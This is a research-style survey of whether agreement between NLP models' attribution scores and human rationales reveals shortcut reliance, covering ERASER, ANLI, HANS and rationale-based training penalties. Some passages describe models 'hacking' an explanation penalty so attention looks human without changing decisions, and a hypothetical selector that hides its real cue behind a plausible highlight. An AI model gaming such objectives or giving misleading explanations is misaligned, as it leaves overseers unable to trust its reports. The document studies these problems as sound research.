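If the method gives every word a continuous score instead, as integrated gradients does, ERASER uses the *area under the precision-recall curve*. A program lowers a score threshold step by step and records the precision and recall of the words above it. The area is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one.

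For the six-word example, suppose the method selects its two top words, 1 and 4. The scores are then as follows:

| Measure | Matched explanation | Unrelated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Overlap ratio | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Precision-recall area | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.96 | 0.44 |

An explanation of a different item thus gets an F1 of 0.50 and an area of 0.75. ERASER's scores don't subtract this baseline, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated explanation would get.

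F1 also depends on how much people mark. If workers highlight 40% of the words in an entailment pair, a program that selects 40% at random will get an F1 of about 0.40. In a neutral pair with 16% highlighted, random selection at the same rate gets about 0.16. A method could therefore seem to agree better with people on entailment only because the highlights are longer. Brandl and Eberle use Cohen's kappa for this reason. Kappa corrects for random marking but not for a tendency to select certain words or positions. Prasad and colleagues use a random explanation to account for that tendency.

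One advantage of ERASER over the ANLI explanations is that several people marked the same items, which gives a human score to compare models with. On e-SNLI, individual annotators had an average F1 of 0.80 against the majority of three annotators. This score is somewhat inflated, because each annotator's own marks helped form the majority. Importance Alignment has no human score for comparison, so it is hard to say whether 0.39 is far below what a model with entirely human-like reasons would get.

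The two approaches also interpret disagreement differently. DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with human rationales only as a measure of plausibility, and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still presents their scores that way. Prasad and colleagues treat a low score as a fact about the model. The calculations are much the same, and we cannot tell from the score alone which interpretation is right.

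### Later studies of model size

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, came closest to repeating the size comparison. They used LIME to score 100 e-SNLI items on four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, with 22 to 304 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The average overlap ratio with human highlights was 0.282 for the smallest model and between 0.254 and 0.259 for the other three. With standard errors of about 0.017, overlap was flat or perhaps declined slightly as model size increased. It was also flat on a set of commonsense questions.

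Accuracy on e-SNLI rose only from 92.0% to 93.2%, so the four models may have been too similar for a difference to appear. Heyen and colleagues also disagree with Prasad and colleagues about where the problem lies. They had expected better models to agree more with people, and they take the flat result as a sign that LIME does not match the models' internal processes.

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) compared 16 transformers on two sets of reviews and one of commonsense questions. When an attention-based method produced the attributions, token F1 fell significantly as model size increased on all three datasets. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back from the output through each layer, token F1 fell significantly on one set of reviews and rose significantly on the commonsense questions. The direction of the size effect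 can therefore depend on the attribution method, even with the same models and human marks. The 16 models also come from several families, so models that differ in size also differ in design and training.

The same study shows that a model's agreement with people depends on whose expectations researchers record. Its annotators belonged to six groups defined by age and ethnicity, and they chose the labels themselves before marking their reasons. On the reviews, models generally agreed most with older annotators and with white annotators. The average token F1 was 0.29, and the gap between a model's best and worst group averaged 0.054, even though Jakobsen and colleagues used only items on which all groups chose the same label.

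Kamp and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that covered a wider range of model sizes, comparing RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) with Vicuna (13 billion). The study found no clear effect of size on agreement with human rationales, and the results depended strongly on the dataset and the attribution method.

The clearest result in the opposite direction comes from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on e-SNLI and film reviews. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to change that label, and then labelled the edited text. The researchers used these edits instead of an attribution method. They measured how often the label actually changed and what share of the edits fell on words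 that people had marked as evidence.

The share of labels that changed and the share of edits on human-marked words both rose with model size, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.78. Doubling a model's size was associated with an increase of 12 percentage points in successful changes. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions.

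The result does not directly contradict the one from ANLI, because the two studies measure different things. To turn a contradiction into an entailment, a model has to change the words that make the texts conflict, which are the words people mark. A model that understands the texts can do this even if its original answer depended on a shortcut. In the bamboo-stick pair, it might replace "not taking money" with "taking money", which would match human highlights well. The same edit would also change the answer of a model that looked only for "not".

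The two measurements moved in opposite directions in one of the study's comparisons. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to name the key words behind their prediction before editing, the edits fell on human-marked words more often but changed the models' answers less often.

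## Whether a mismatch indicates a shortcut

If models that match human expectations rely less on shortcuts, they should also do better on HANS, where the overlap heuristics give the wrong answer on half of the pairs. Prasad and colleagues tested this on their eight models. The test assumes that annotators do not generally expect models to use such heuristics.

### The check against HANS

Prasad and colleagues correlated HANS accuracy with Importance Alignment on the 60 items their experts had marked. None of the three correlations was statistically significant.

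| Alignment score | Correlation with HANS accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Soft | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| Expert | 0.23 | 0.17 |

This could mean that alignment has nothing to do with these shortcuts, or that the test was too small to show a connection. A confidence interval helps to tell which. Eight models with five seeds each give 40 data points, which roughly fits the p-value for the expert score. On the scale of the Fisher transform, the 95% interval for that score is

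$$\operatorname{arctanh}(0.23) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{40 - 3}} \approx 0.23 \pm 0.32$$

The interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5 when converted back to correlations. Alignment would be a rough but useful guide to which models rely on the heuristics if the correlation were 0.5, but useless if it were −0.1.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the five seeds of each model share a design and pretraining and so are not independent. If we counted each model once, the same correlation would have an interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. The right interval is somewhere between the two, so the null result is weak evidence either way.

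Overall HANS accuracy is also a crude measure of shortcut reliance, because a model that always answers entailment and a model that guesses randomly both get 50%. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs alone would separate them, since the first would get 0% and the second 50%.

The paper's appendix also reports 15 correlations for individual heuristics. Only one is significant at the 5% level, a correlation of −0.39 between the soft score and accuracy on the subsequence pairs. Models that matched expectations better did worse on these pairs, the opposite of the expected pattern. This probably means little, because 15 independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 54% of the time. The soft score also agreed only weakly with the experts' marks.

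The expert score correlates positively with overall HANS accuracy but negatively with accuracy on each of the three heuristics (−0.18, −0.19 and −0.27). HANS has the same number of pairs for each heuristic, so overall accuracy is the average of the three accuracies, and a score that correlates negatively with all three cannot correlate positively with their average. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the separate correlations must cover different pairs or different models from the overall one. If they cover only the pairs on which the heuristics fail, they are the better test of shortcut reliance, and they are slight evidence against the method.

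Prasad and colleagues think they found no correlation because HANS and their own scores are based on different definitions of human-like behaviour. HANS tests whether a model follows simple, general rules that a human-like model should not follow. The ANLI explanations describe what someone expected on one example, and no easily stated principle connects these expectations. Prasad and colleagues recommend considering both definitions together.

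That explanation is plausible, but it implies that the method has a serious gap, because the overlap heuristics it misses are among the best-documented shortcuts in NLI. The comparison also used alignment scores from ANLI's long passages but accuracies from HANS's short template sentences. Computing alignment on the HANS pairs themselves would be a more direct test, but there are reasons to think it would miss the heuristics too.

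### A shortcut that matches expectations

Take the HANS pair "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". The premise does not entail the hypothesis, and a careful reader might explain that "the doctor danced, not the actor". Suppose a model ignores word order and answers entailment because the hypothesis's content words all occur in the premise. Suppose also that a perfectly faithful attribution method divides the credit equally among the shared words. The hard measure then gives this comparison:

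| | The | doctor | near | the | actor | danced | The | actor | danced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected importance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model importance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The correlation is 0.80 even though the model used a shortcut and got the answer wrong. Only the zero for "doctor" indicates a problem.

Even that sign disappears for "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy and colleagues found that BERT was never right on this type of pair. Both sentences contain the same content words, and a reader who explains who called whom has to mention all of them. A model that only counts shared words would also rely on all of them equally, so the correlation would be 1.

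The scores in both examples don't show how the reader and the model combined the words. A better attribution method would not fix this, because the scores are already faithful by assumption.

A shortcut can also go unnoticed if developers have trained a system to produce explanations that look human. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems in which a *selector* picks out some words of the input and a *predictor* chooses the label from those words. Researchers often treat the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor sees nothing else.

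Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system in which a selector highlights words in a film review and passes them to a predictor, which labels the review. Developers have trained the selector to imitate human highlights, and "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data. The review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector might choose a negative label because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", since people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The predictor then answers negative, and the highlighted word is the one a person would have marked. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer, but comparing the highlights with human marks would not reveal the problem.

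That system is fictional, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the selectors of three real systems pass on information that readers would not notice. They trained a classifier to predict each system's answer from only the positions of the selected words. It did better than chance in every test they completed, though sometimes only slightly. On film reviews, it correctly predicted 69% of one system's answers and 54% of another's, where chance was 50%. They note that the predictors could therefore have used the positions, but that this does not prove they did.

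### A mismatch without a shortcut

The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a model relies on a good cue that nobody named. In one ANLI example from Nie and colleagues, the passage says that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons which act at a distance". The hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat is labeled a contradiction. The writer explained that they are good for hand-to-hand combat but not ranged.

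Suppose a model predicts contradiction mainly because of the word "contrast", which shows that the passage contrasts two kinds of weapon. This is a sound reason, and the person who wrote the explanation may well have used it too. But the explanation does not contain "contrast", so the hard measure scores the word 0 and the model appears to depart from human expectations. An expert could mark the word anyway, but only by guessing that the writer had it in mind.

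Such omissions seem to be common, since RoBERTa's accuracy fell when Carton and colleagues gave it only the words that people had highlighted in e-SNLI. Some of the missing words probably provided legitimate context, but the results can't separate the effect of losing that context from the effect of losing spurious cues.

A model may also use evidence that people don't know about. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the hypothetical case of a model that detects early-stage cancer from scans more accurately than doctors do. If its training labels came from follow-up visits, which show who later developed cancer, the model could learn signs that doctors miss. The paper also notes that if a model relies on spurious correlations, correct explanations of its decisions should match human expectations poorly.

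A correct explanation of a model's decision should match people's expectations poorly both when the model reasons worse than people and when it has found something they overlooked. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as accuracy on new data.

Evidence people missed probably explains little of the ANLI result, because the models got every scored item wrong. Such evidence matters more when a model is about as accurate as people or better, because the unexpected cues it uses are then more likely to be good ones.

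*EXSUM* also gives some idea of how often an accurate model departs from expectations. The paper proposes a way to test general claims about attribution scores, such as "stop words have almost no influence". Zhou and colleagues applied it to a RoBERTa model that was 95.6% accurate at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used SHAP scores, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Only 64% of the stop words scored between −0.05 and 0.05, so more than a third noticeably influenced the model, which most people would not expect.

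Claims about emotional words did no better. In one review, "memorable" scored 0.48. Only 3.1% of more positive words, such as "flawless", scored at least as high, although one would naturally expect them to. To be right about 90% of the time, a claim about these words' scores has to allow anything from −0.01 to 1, a range too wide to be informative.

Zhou and colleagues link the stop-word scores to grammar. SHAP masks words, a sentence without its stop words is ungrammatical, and the model rated ungrammatical sentences more negatively. One could call this a mild shortcut or just a side effect of testing the model on ungrammatical sentences. Either way, mismatches with expectations were common in a model that was nearly always right. If they are equally common in NLI models, a mismatch on a single item is very weak evidence of a shortcut.

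A third possible cause is that the attribution scores are wrong. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) warns against assuming this whenever the scores look absurd. Its example is a question-answering model that was trained with questions but could still give the same answers when the experimenters replaced the questions with empty strings. People consider the question essential, so faithful scores for this model would disagree with their marks.

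A mismatch would correctly indicate a problem with that model. But the experimenters found the problem by deleting the questions. Without that test, an observer could just as easily have blamed the mismatch on the attribution method.

### What the ANLI explanations leave out

Prasad and colleagues motivate their method with models that make right decisions for the wrong reasons, but their data includes explanations only for wrong decisions, so those are the only ones they score. Nie and colleagues, who collected the data, report that writers fooled the model in 18.5% of attempts, a figure from before other workers checked the labels. Nobody explained the remaining 81.5%, in which the model gave the label the writer intended.

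A shortcut detector would be most useful when the model answers correctly, because a shortcut behind a right answer stays hidden until the data change. Developers can already see that something has failed when the answer is wrong. Prasad and colleagues suggest collecting explanations for correct answers too, which would let researchers study successes and failures separately.

The writers were also explaining errors made by different models from the eight that Prasad and colleagues scored, though results from Nie and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. In the second and third rounds, each attempt was against a RoBERTa model drawn at random from a group. These groups later scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds' test sets, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses of that class of model, not quirks of a single one.

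The weaknesses seem to extend somewhat beyond the models that the writers were trying to fool. No writer in those two rounds worked against a BERT model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, yet it got about 29% on both test sets. But two models can fail on the same item for different reasons, so an explanation that is right about one may be wrong about the other. The recurrent network and the bag-of-words model differ from the targeted models even more than this BERT model does.

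A more basic problem is that the method can miss a suspected shortcut when the writer names it in the explanation, as at least one writer did. Nie and colleagues print an item in which a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The correct label is entailment, but the model answered neutral. The writer explained why the label was right and added that the word "believe" may have made the system treat the statement as ambiguous.

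If the writer was right, the model took "believed", a word about mental states, as a sign of uncertainty, which is a shortcut. But the word occurs in the explanation, so relying on it would raise the model's alignment score.

Another explanation leads to the opposite error. The passage reports a journalist's assassination, and the hypothesis is that another individual "laid waste" to him. The label is entailment, but the model answered neutral, and the writer of the explanation thought it had probably not recognised the phrase "laid waste". The writer therefore expected the model to make little use of these words, but the hard measure gives "laid" and "waste" a 1 because the explanation quotes them. A model that ignored the phrase, as the writer predicted, would appear to go against human expectations.

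In both items, a model that behaved as the writer predicted would get the wrong kind of score. Prasad and colleagues recommend that future datasets record the reasons for a label separately from the reasons for a model's error. The second record would also be useful on its own as a list of suspected shortcuts.

### Starting from a suspected shortcut

Attributions have given better results when researchers use them to look for a particular bad heuristic. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, consider a developer with several models that do equally well on familiar data. The developer has only ten labelled examples of a new kind of data and wants to know which model will do best on it. Their method has three steps:

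1. Think of a heuristic that works on the familiar data but would fail on the new data.
2. Write a formula that measures, from the attribution scores, how closely a model follows that heuristic.
3. Average the result over the ten examples and rank the models, putting those that follow the heuristic most closely at the bottom.

For the subsequence pairs in HANS, the formula compares the attribution scores of the words that appear in both sentences. For the constituent pairs, it uses the score of a word that changes the meaning of a clause, such as "unless" in "Unless the doctors ran, the lawyers encouraged the scientists". A model that ignores "unless" will wrongly predict that this sentence entails "The doctors ran".

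The third test used PAWS, a dataset of question pairs, and the model had to judge whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. The pairs have swapped words, as in "What factors cause a good person to become bad?" and the same question with "good" and "bad" exchanged. For this test, the formula averages the scores of the swapped words.

Under this approach, the same attribution scores can mean the opposite of what they mean under Importance Alignment. Singhal and colleagues say that a high total score on the shared words can indicate that a model follows the subsequence heuristic. In the pair about the doctor and the actor, high scores for "actor" and "danced" would therefore suggest a shortcut, whereas under Importance Alignment they count as agreement with people.

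Singhal and colleagues gave copies of RoBERTa varying amounts of extra training on examples from the new data, so that the models would differ in a known way. The copies' accuracy on the subsequence pairs ranged from 67% to nearly 100%. They then drew at least 400 random samples of ten examples and counted how often each method put two models in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. The simplest alternative was to rank the models by their accuracy on the same ten examples.

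| Ranking method | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 90.6% | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Heuristic formula, SHAP | 91.3% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| Heuristic formula, LIME | 88.5% | 79.4% | 98.2% |
| Heuristic formula, integrated gradients | 85.8% | 79.2% | 85.6% |

With SHAP, the formulas did better than accuracy on all three tests, though by less than one percentage point on the subsequence pairs. The SHAP results may overstate the formulas' advantage, because Singhal and colleagues chose SHAP for their main results after finding it performed best in this setting. With integrated gradients, which Prasad and colleagues used, the formulas did worse than accuracy on every test.

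Accuracy is a hard measure to improve on for HANS and PAWS because their examples were built to expose the heuristics, so even ten labelled pairs make a small behavioural test. Attributions can add more when two models have similar accuracy. On an artificial dataset, one formula always ranked a 98% accurate model above a 95% accurate one, while accuracy on ten examples ranked them correctly only 58% of the time.

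The formulas also depended on knowing what to look for. A general formula, which compared the highest attribution score in each of the two texts, did worse than accuracy on all three tests and ranked only 50.6% of pairs correctly on the constituent test. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that attributions are a poor way to discover spurious signals nobody has thought of.

The method became unreliable when the models had different designs. On PAWS, the formula based on shared words nearly always ranked RoBERTa above both ELECTRA and DeBERTa. This ranking was right for a RoBERTa model with 82.9% accuracy on the full dataset, but wrong for one with 69.7%, which was less accurate than either of the others. The attribution scores evidently reflected a model's design rather than how well it would do on new data.

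The same problem could affect Prasad and colleagues' comparison of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Comparing versions of one model, as Singhal and colleagues did with RoBERTa, would reduce the problem.

### Whether matching expectations is worth pursuing anyway

Developers might want models to match human expectations even if a mismatch is a poor sign of a shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against making plausibility a goal for explanations. People read an explanation to understand the decision, but a system designed to be plausible serves to persuade them that the decision was right. These aims conflict most when the decision is wrong, because a convincing explanation then hides the error. They compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie. They think an explanation should make the steps of a decision clear and let readers judge whether the steps are plausible.

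But their argument is about explanations, while Prasad and colleagues want the decisions themselves to match what people expect. If a model labels the bamboo-stick pair a contradiction because selling conflicts with not taking money, an explanation that mentions both is plausible and true. The objection applies to Importance Alignment only if developers can raise the score without changing how the model decides, for example by making its attributions look more human.

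Prasad and colleagues think high alignment is worth pursuing even if it makes models less accurate at first. In support, they cite research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that people make better decisions with an AI system's help when they know where it succeeds and fails. Bansal and colleagues therefore consider predictable performance "worth a slight sacrifice in AI accuracy".

This is a good reason to want predictable models, but it does not make agreement about which words matter a test for shortcuts. In their earlier article, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights do not show how the system decides.

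Agreement about words doesn't guarantee predictability either. The model that counts shared words relies on "judge" and "lawyer", exactly as a reader would expect, but gives an answer the reader wouldn't expect. By contrast, a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" is easy to predict if you know the rule, even though the rule is a shortcut.

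## Training models to rely on the words people expect

Comparing finished models can only show whether agreement with people and reliance on shortcuts are correlated. Developers can also raise agreement by training a model to rely on the words people marked, then check whether its reliance on shortcuts falls, as it should if the two are closely related.

### A penalty for disagreeing with people

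Training adjusts a model to make a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe the main way of using highlighted words, which is to add a second term to the loss. With a weight for that term, the general form is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(a, \hat{a})$$

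- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for giving the wrong label, usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right one.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ measures the distance between the human rationale $a$ and the model's own word scores $\hat{a}$, which come from an attribution method.
- $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement with people counts compared with wrong labels.

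Suppose an annotator highlighted "selling", "not", "taking" and "money" in the bamboo-stick pair, so each word has a target attention weight of 0.25. The model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95, but puts 0.70 of its attention on "not" and 0.10 on each of the other three words. The task loss is $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. If the distance is the sum of squared differences, the second term is $(0.70 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times (0.10 - 0.25)^2 = 0.27$. If $\lambda$ is 1, most of the loss comes from the attention weights, and training will push them towards 0.25 each.

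The model needs the highlights only during training. But the formula doesn't restrict how the model reaches the target weights, so the model can reach them without changing how it chooses the label.

### Guiding attention in NLI

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT on SNLI in this way. BERT predicts the label from a special token at the start of the input. In the last layer, they guided the attention from that token to the input words. Guiding three of that layer's twelve sets of attention weights worked best. The targets combined the words that e-SNLI's annotators highlighted with the words in their written explanations.

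The table shows accuracy averaged over 25 training runs. The hard SNLI pairs are the ones that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Test set | Ordinary BERT | With guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| SNLI, hard pairs | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| HANS | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| ANLI | 31.8% | 31.4% |

The improvements on SNLI and MultiNLI are small but reliable. The improvement on HANS is no longer significant after a correction for testing on seven datasets, and the accuracy of 58.4% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

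Agreement with people rose far more. When Stacey and colleagues used the attention weights to predict which words annotators had highlighted, the F1 score rose from 49.8 to 69.1 out of 100 for the hypothesis and from 0.03 to 56.9 for the premise. These gains probably exaggerate how much the model changed. Ordinary BERT directed much of this attention at full stops and other tokens that nobody would highlight, so its attention weights may have been a poor guide to what it relied on.

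The result on HANS may be weak partly because a model following an overlap heuristic relies on the same shared words that people would highlight, so the penalty doesn't discourage the heuristic.

Still, the highlights did contain useful information. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the training with the targets shuffled among the words of each sentence, BERT did worse than with no guidance at all (89.5% on SNLI and 78.8% on the hard pairs). Stacey and colleagues suggest that guided models do better on hard pairs because they pay more attention to the premise, whose share of the attention rose from 23% to 51% when all twelve sets were guided. But the premise and hypothesis were shuffled separately, so the shuffled targets assigned just as much attention to the premise. More attention to the premise is therefore not enough by itself, and it must also matter which words receive it.

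### Naming shortcut words and training against them

Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, use human attention to identify shortcut words before training against them. Their "human attention" does not come from people. It comes from EZ-Reader, a computer model that simulates how long a reader looks at each word. The method scores words as follows:

1. Train a model on the task and record how much attention it pays to each word.
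2. For each word $t$ and label $y$, calculate how strongly they go together, counting each occurrence of the word by the attention it received: $\text{ALMI}(t, y) = p(t, y) \log \frac{p(y \mid t)}{p(y)}$.
3. Repeat step 2 with the simulated human attention, and rescale both lists to run from 0 to 1. Call the results $I^n$ for the neural model and $I^h$ for the simulated reader.
4. Calculate each word's *shortcut degree*, $(I^n - I^h)/I^n$. It is high when the model pays more attention to a label's typical word than a reader would.

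For contradiction in MultiNLI, "no" scores 1.00 with the model's attention and 0.94 with the reader's, so its shortcut degree is 0.06. "Not" scores 0.83 and 0.79, so its shortcut degree is about 0.05. The two sets of scores are nearly the same throughout, so the ranking depends on differences of a few hundredths. The full stop token ranks first, followed by "no", "not" and "never". Ren and Xiong consider this an improvement because the full stop carries little meaning.

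The list contains the best-known NLI cues, but they were already at the top when Ren and Xiong used only the model's attention. EZ-Reader also simulates ordinary reading rather than the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. How long a reader looks at "not" doesn't show whether they would accept the word as a reason for a label.

Ren and Xiong then train a second copy of the model, which learns partly from the correct labels and partly from the first copy's probabilities. When a pair contains many shortcut words, they flatten these probabilities so that the second copy learns to be less confident. If $P_{i,j}$ is the first copy's raw score for label $j$ on pair $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the total shortcut degree of the pair's words, the flattened probability is

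$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\bigl(P_{i,j} / (T + \beta_i)\bigr)}{\sum_{l} \exp\bigl(P_{i,l} / (T + \beta_i)\bigr)}$$

Here $T$ is a constant. With $T = 1$ and raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for the three labels, the top label gets a probability of 0.94 for a pair without shortcut words and 0.74 for a pair with $\beta_i = 1$. A separate penalty pulls the second copy's attention towards the simulated human attention.

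The full method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.1%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI's familiar genres rose slightly too, from 84.2% to 84.7%. Ren and Xiong also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 61.5% |
| Full method | 70.1% |
| Without the attention penalty | 68.9% |
| Without the comparison with human attention in step 4 | 66.3% |
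| Without extra flattening for shortcut words | 64.2% |

The attention penalty, the part that directly raises agreement, made the least difference. Most of the gain depended on making the model less confident on pairs with suspected cues. The comparison with human attention seems to help choose those pairs, but two earlier methods that use no human attention reached 69.2% and 69.1% on HANS. The results also include no measure of variation between training runs, so a one-point difference may mean little.

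### Whether the model changes or only its scores

Stacey and colleagues measured agreement using the same attention weights that they had trained. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz tested whether other attribution methods would also show the change in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024). They trained a RoBERTa-based model to classify short film-review excerpts as positive or negative, with penalties based on several attribution methods, including last-layer attention and *attention rollout*, which combines the attention weights of all layers. They then measured agreement using DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network and had not been used in training.

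In the table, agreement is the percent chance that a word people marked scores higher than a word they did not mark, so random scores would get 50. The last two columns give F1 scores on two out-of-distribution sets of film reviews, Movies and IMDB. All figures are averages, with the F1 scores averaged over 15 training runs.

| Training | Agreement, trained method | Agreement, DecompX | Movies | IMDB |
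|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 (attention), 27.9 (rollout) | 57.5 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Penalty on rollout | 28.7 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Strict limit on rollout | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 89.2 |

The penalty on last-layer attention more than doubled agreement with the words people marked when agreement was measured using that attention, but agreement measured using DecompX barely changed. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the penalty. The last layer's attention matches the words people marked, while the earlier layers, where other words can still influence the answer, change little.

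The out-of-distribution scores improved anyway, and the penalty on rollout improved them nearly as much without raising agreement by any measure. So greater reliance on the marked words can't explain the improvement. Part of it came from fewer training runs turning out badly.

To force a real change, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted penalty with a limit that kept $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ close to the lowest value the model could reach. When they used rollout, the limit raised agreement on every attribution method they tried, but the model did worse on all four out-of-distribution datasets on which they compared accuracy.

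This is evidence against the idea that more human-like reliance makes a model more robust, at least for sentiment. But the study used only one pretrained model and didn't test for particular shortcuts, and a model can lose accuracy because the marked words leave out useful context. Stacey and colleagues' NLI models may have changed more deeply, since attention to the premise also rose in the layer below the one they guided (from 31% to 55% with three guided sets). But attending more to the premise isn't the same as relying on the words people highlighted.

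### Newer tests on language models

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) found a similar gap between agreement and behaviour. A well-known shortcut in hate speech classifiers is treating the mere mention of a social group as a sign of hate. When Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT's attention on the words annotators had marked, its ERASER overlap score rose from 0.13 to 0.54, but its accuracy hardly changed (from 69.0% to 69.6%).

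One of their bias scores tests for the shortcut almost directly. It measures how well a classifier separates harmless posts that mention a group from toxic posts that don't, which is difficult for a model that reacts to group names. This score rose only from 0.709 to 0.718. The score for separating toxic from harmless posts when both mention a group fell from 0.762 to 0.714, and the score for recognising toxic posts that mention a group rose from 0.757 to 0.835. The model did not consistently become less biased, even though agreement had quadrupled.

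*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested attention penalties more broadly, on BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo in 14 settings, including e-SNLI. Depending on the model, the average F1 score improved in six to eight of the 14 settings, about what we would expect if the penalty had no effect. Five of the six improvements for BERT looked consistent across training runs, but none of the six for GPT-Neo did. These consistency checks are rough because each setting had only three runs.

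The clearest gain was in recognising arguments on topics missing from the training data, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. A model that has learned a topic's vocabulary instead of the structure of arguments would fail on new topics, so BERT's gain may well reflect less reliance on a shortcut. None of the other three models had a similar gain. Kamp and colleagues point out that a penalty can lower ordinary test scores by discouraging a shortcut that had been raising them.

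All four of these models have at most 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), researchers trained larger models, which process both images and text, on written reasons instead of marked words. The shortcut was to give a positive answer just because the image contained something related to the message. After training, the share of positive answers that relied on this shortcut fell from 65% to 26% for Phi and from 20% to 13% for Qwen, and LLaVA improved a little. For Gemma, the share rose from 1.8% to 4.4% of all positive answers and from 0.7% to 10% of wrong ones. The effect of training on human reasons evidently depends on the model.

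### Planted shortcuts in images

Most of these experiments could not show directly how much a model relied on a shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, could, because they planted the shortcuts themselves. Their study concerns images, not language. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained models to name the item, choosing from ten classes. Each training set had one of three shortcuts:

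- **Patch:** a coloured square in the top left corner.
- **Background:** the kind of scene behind the item.
- **Colour:** a tint over the whole image.

The shortcut matched the right class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the out-of-distribution test, it matched the right class in only 10% of images, as it would by chance. The more often the shortcut matched in training, the worse an ordinary model did on this test, so the models were using it.

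The outline of the clothing item served as the rationale. It came from the way the experimenters had built the images, so it was more exact than human marks usually are. They used it in two main ways:

1. **Penalise the attributions.** One penalty adds up the attribution scores outside the outline, and another measures how much the whole attribution map differs from the outline. Both use gradients, like the simplest attribution methods for text.
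2. **Change the training images.** The model also trains on copies that show only the item, with everything else replaced by a plain background. Its loss on these copies is the ordinary one for a wrong label.

The experimenters measured agreement as the share of attribution that falls inside the outline. The attribution penalties raised agreement by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised out-of-distribution accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the item alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but had a smaller effect on agreement. These accuracy gains may be slightly too high, because the experimenters chose the weight $\lambda$ that did best on the same out-of-distribution images.

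They also tested each model on the item alone and on the shortcut alone. Training on the item alone most reliably shifted the models from using the shortcut to using the item, especially for patches and strongly predictive backgrounds. It worked less well for colour because the tint also covers the item, so cutting away the background doesn't remove the tint.

Many language shortcuts resemble the tint in this respect. If people highlight "not taking money", a model trained only on the highlighted words will still receive the word "not". Training on highlights could remove a cue like the full stop but would leave negation and word overlap largely in place.

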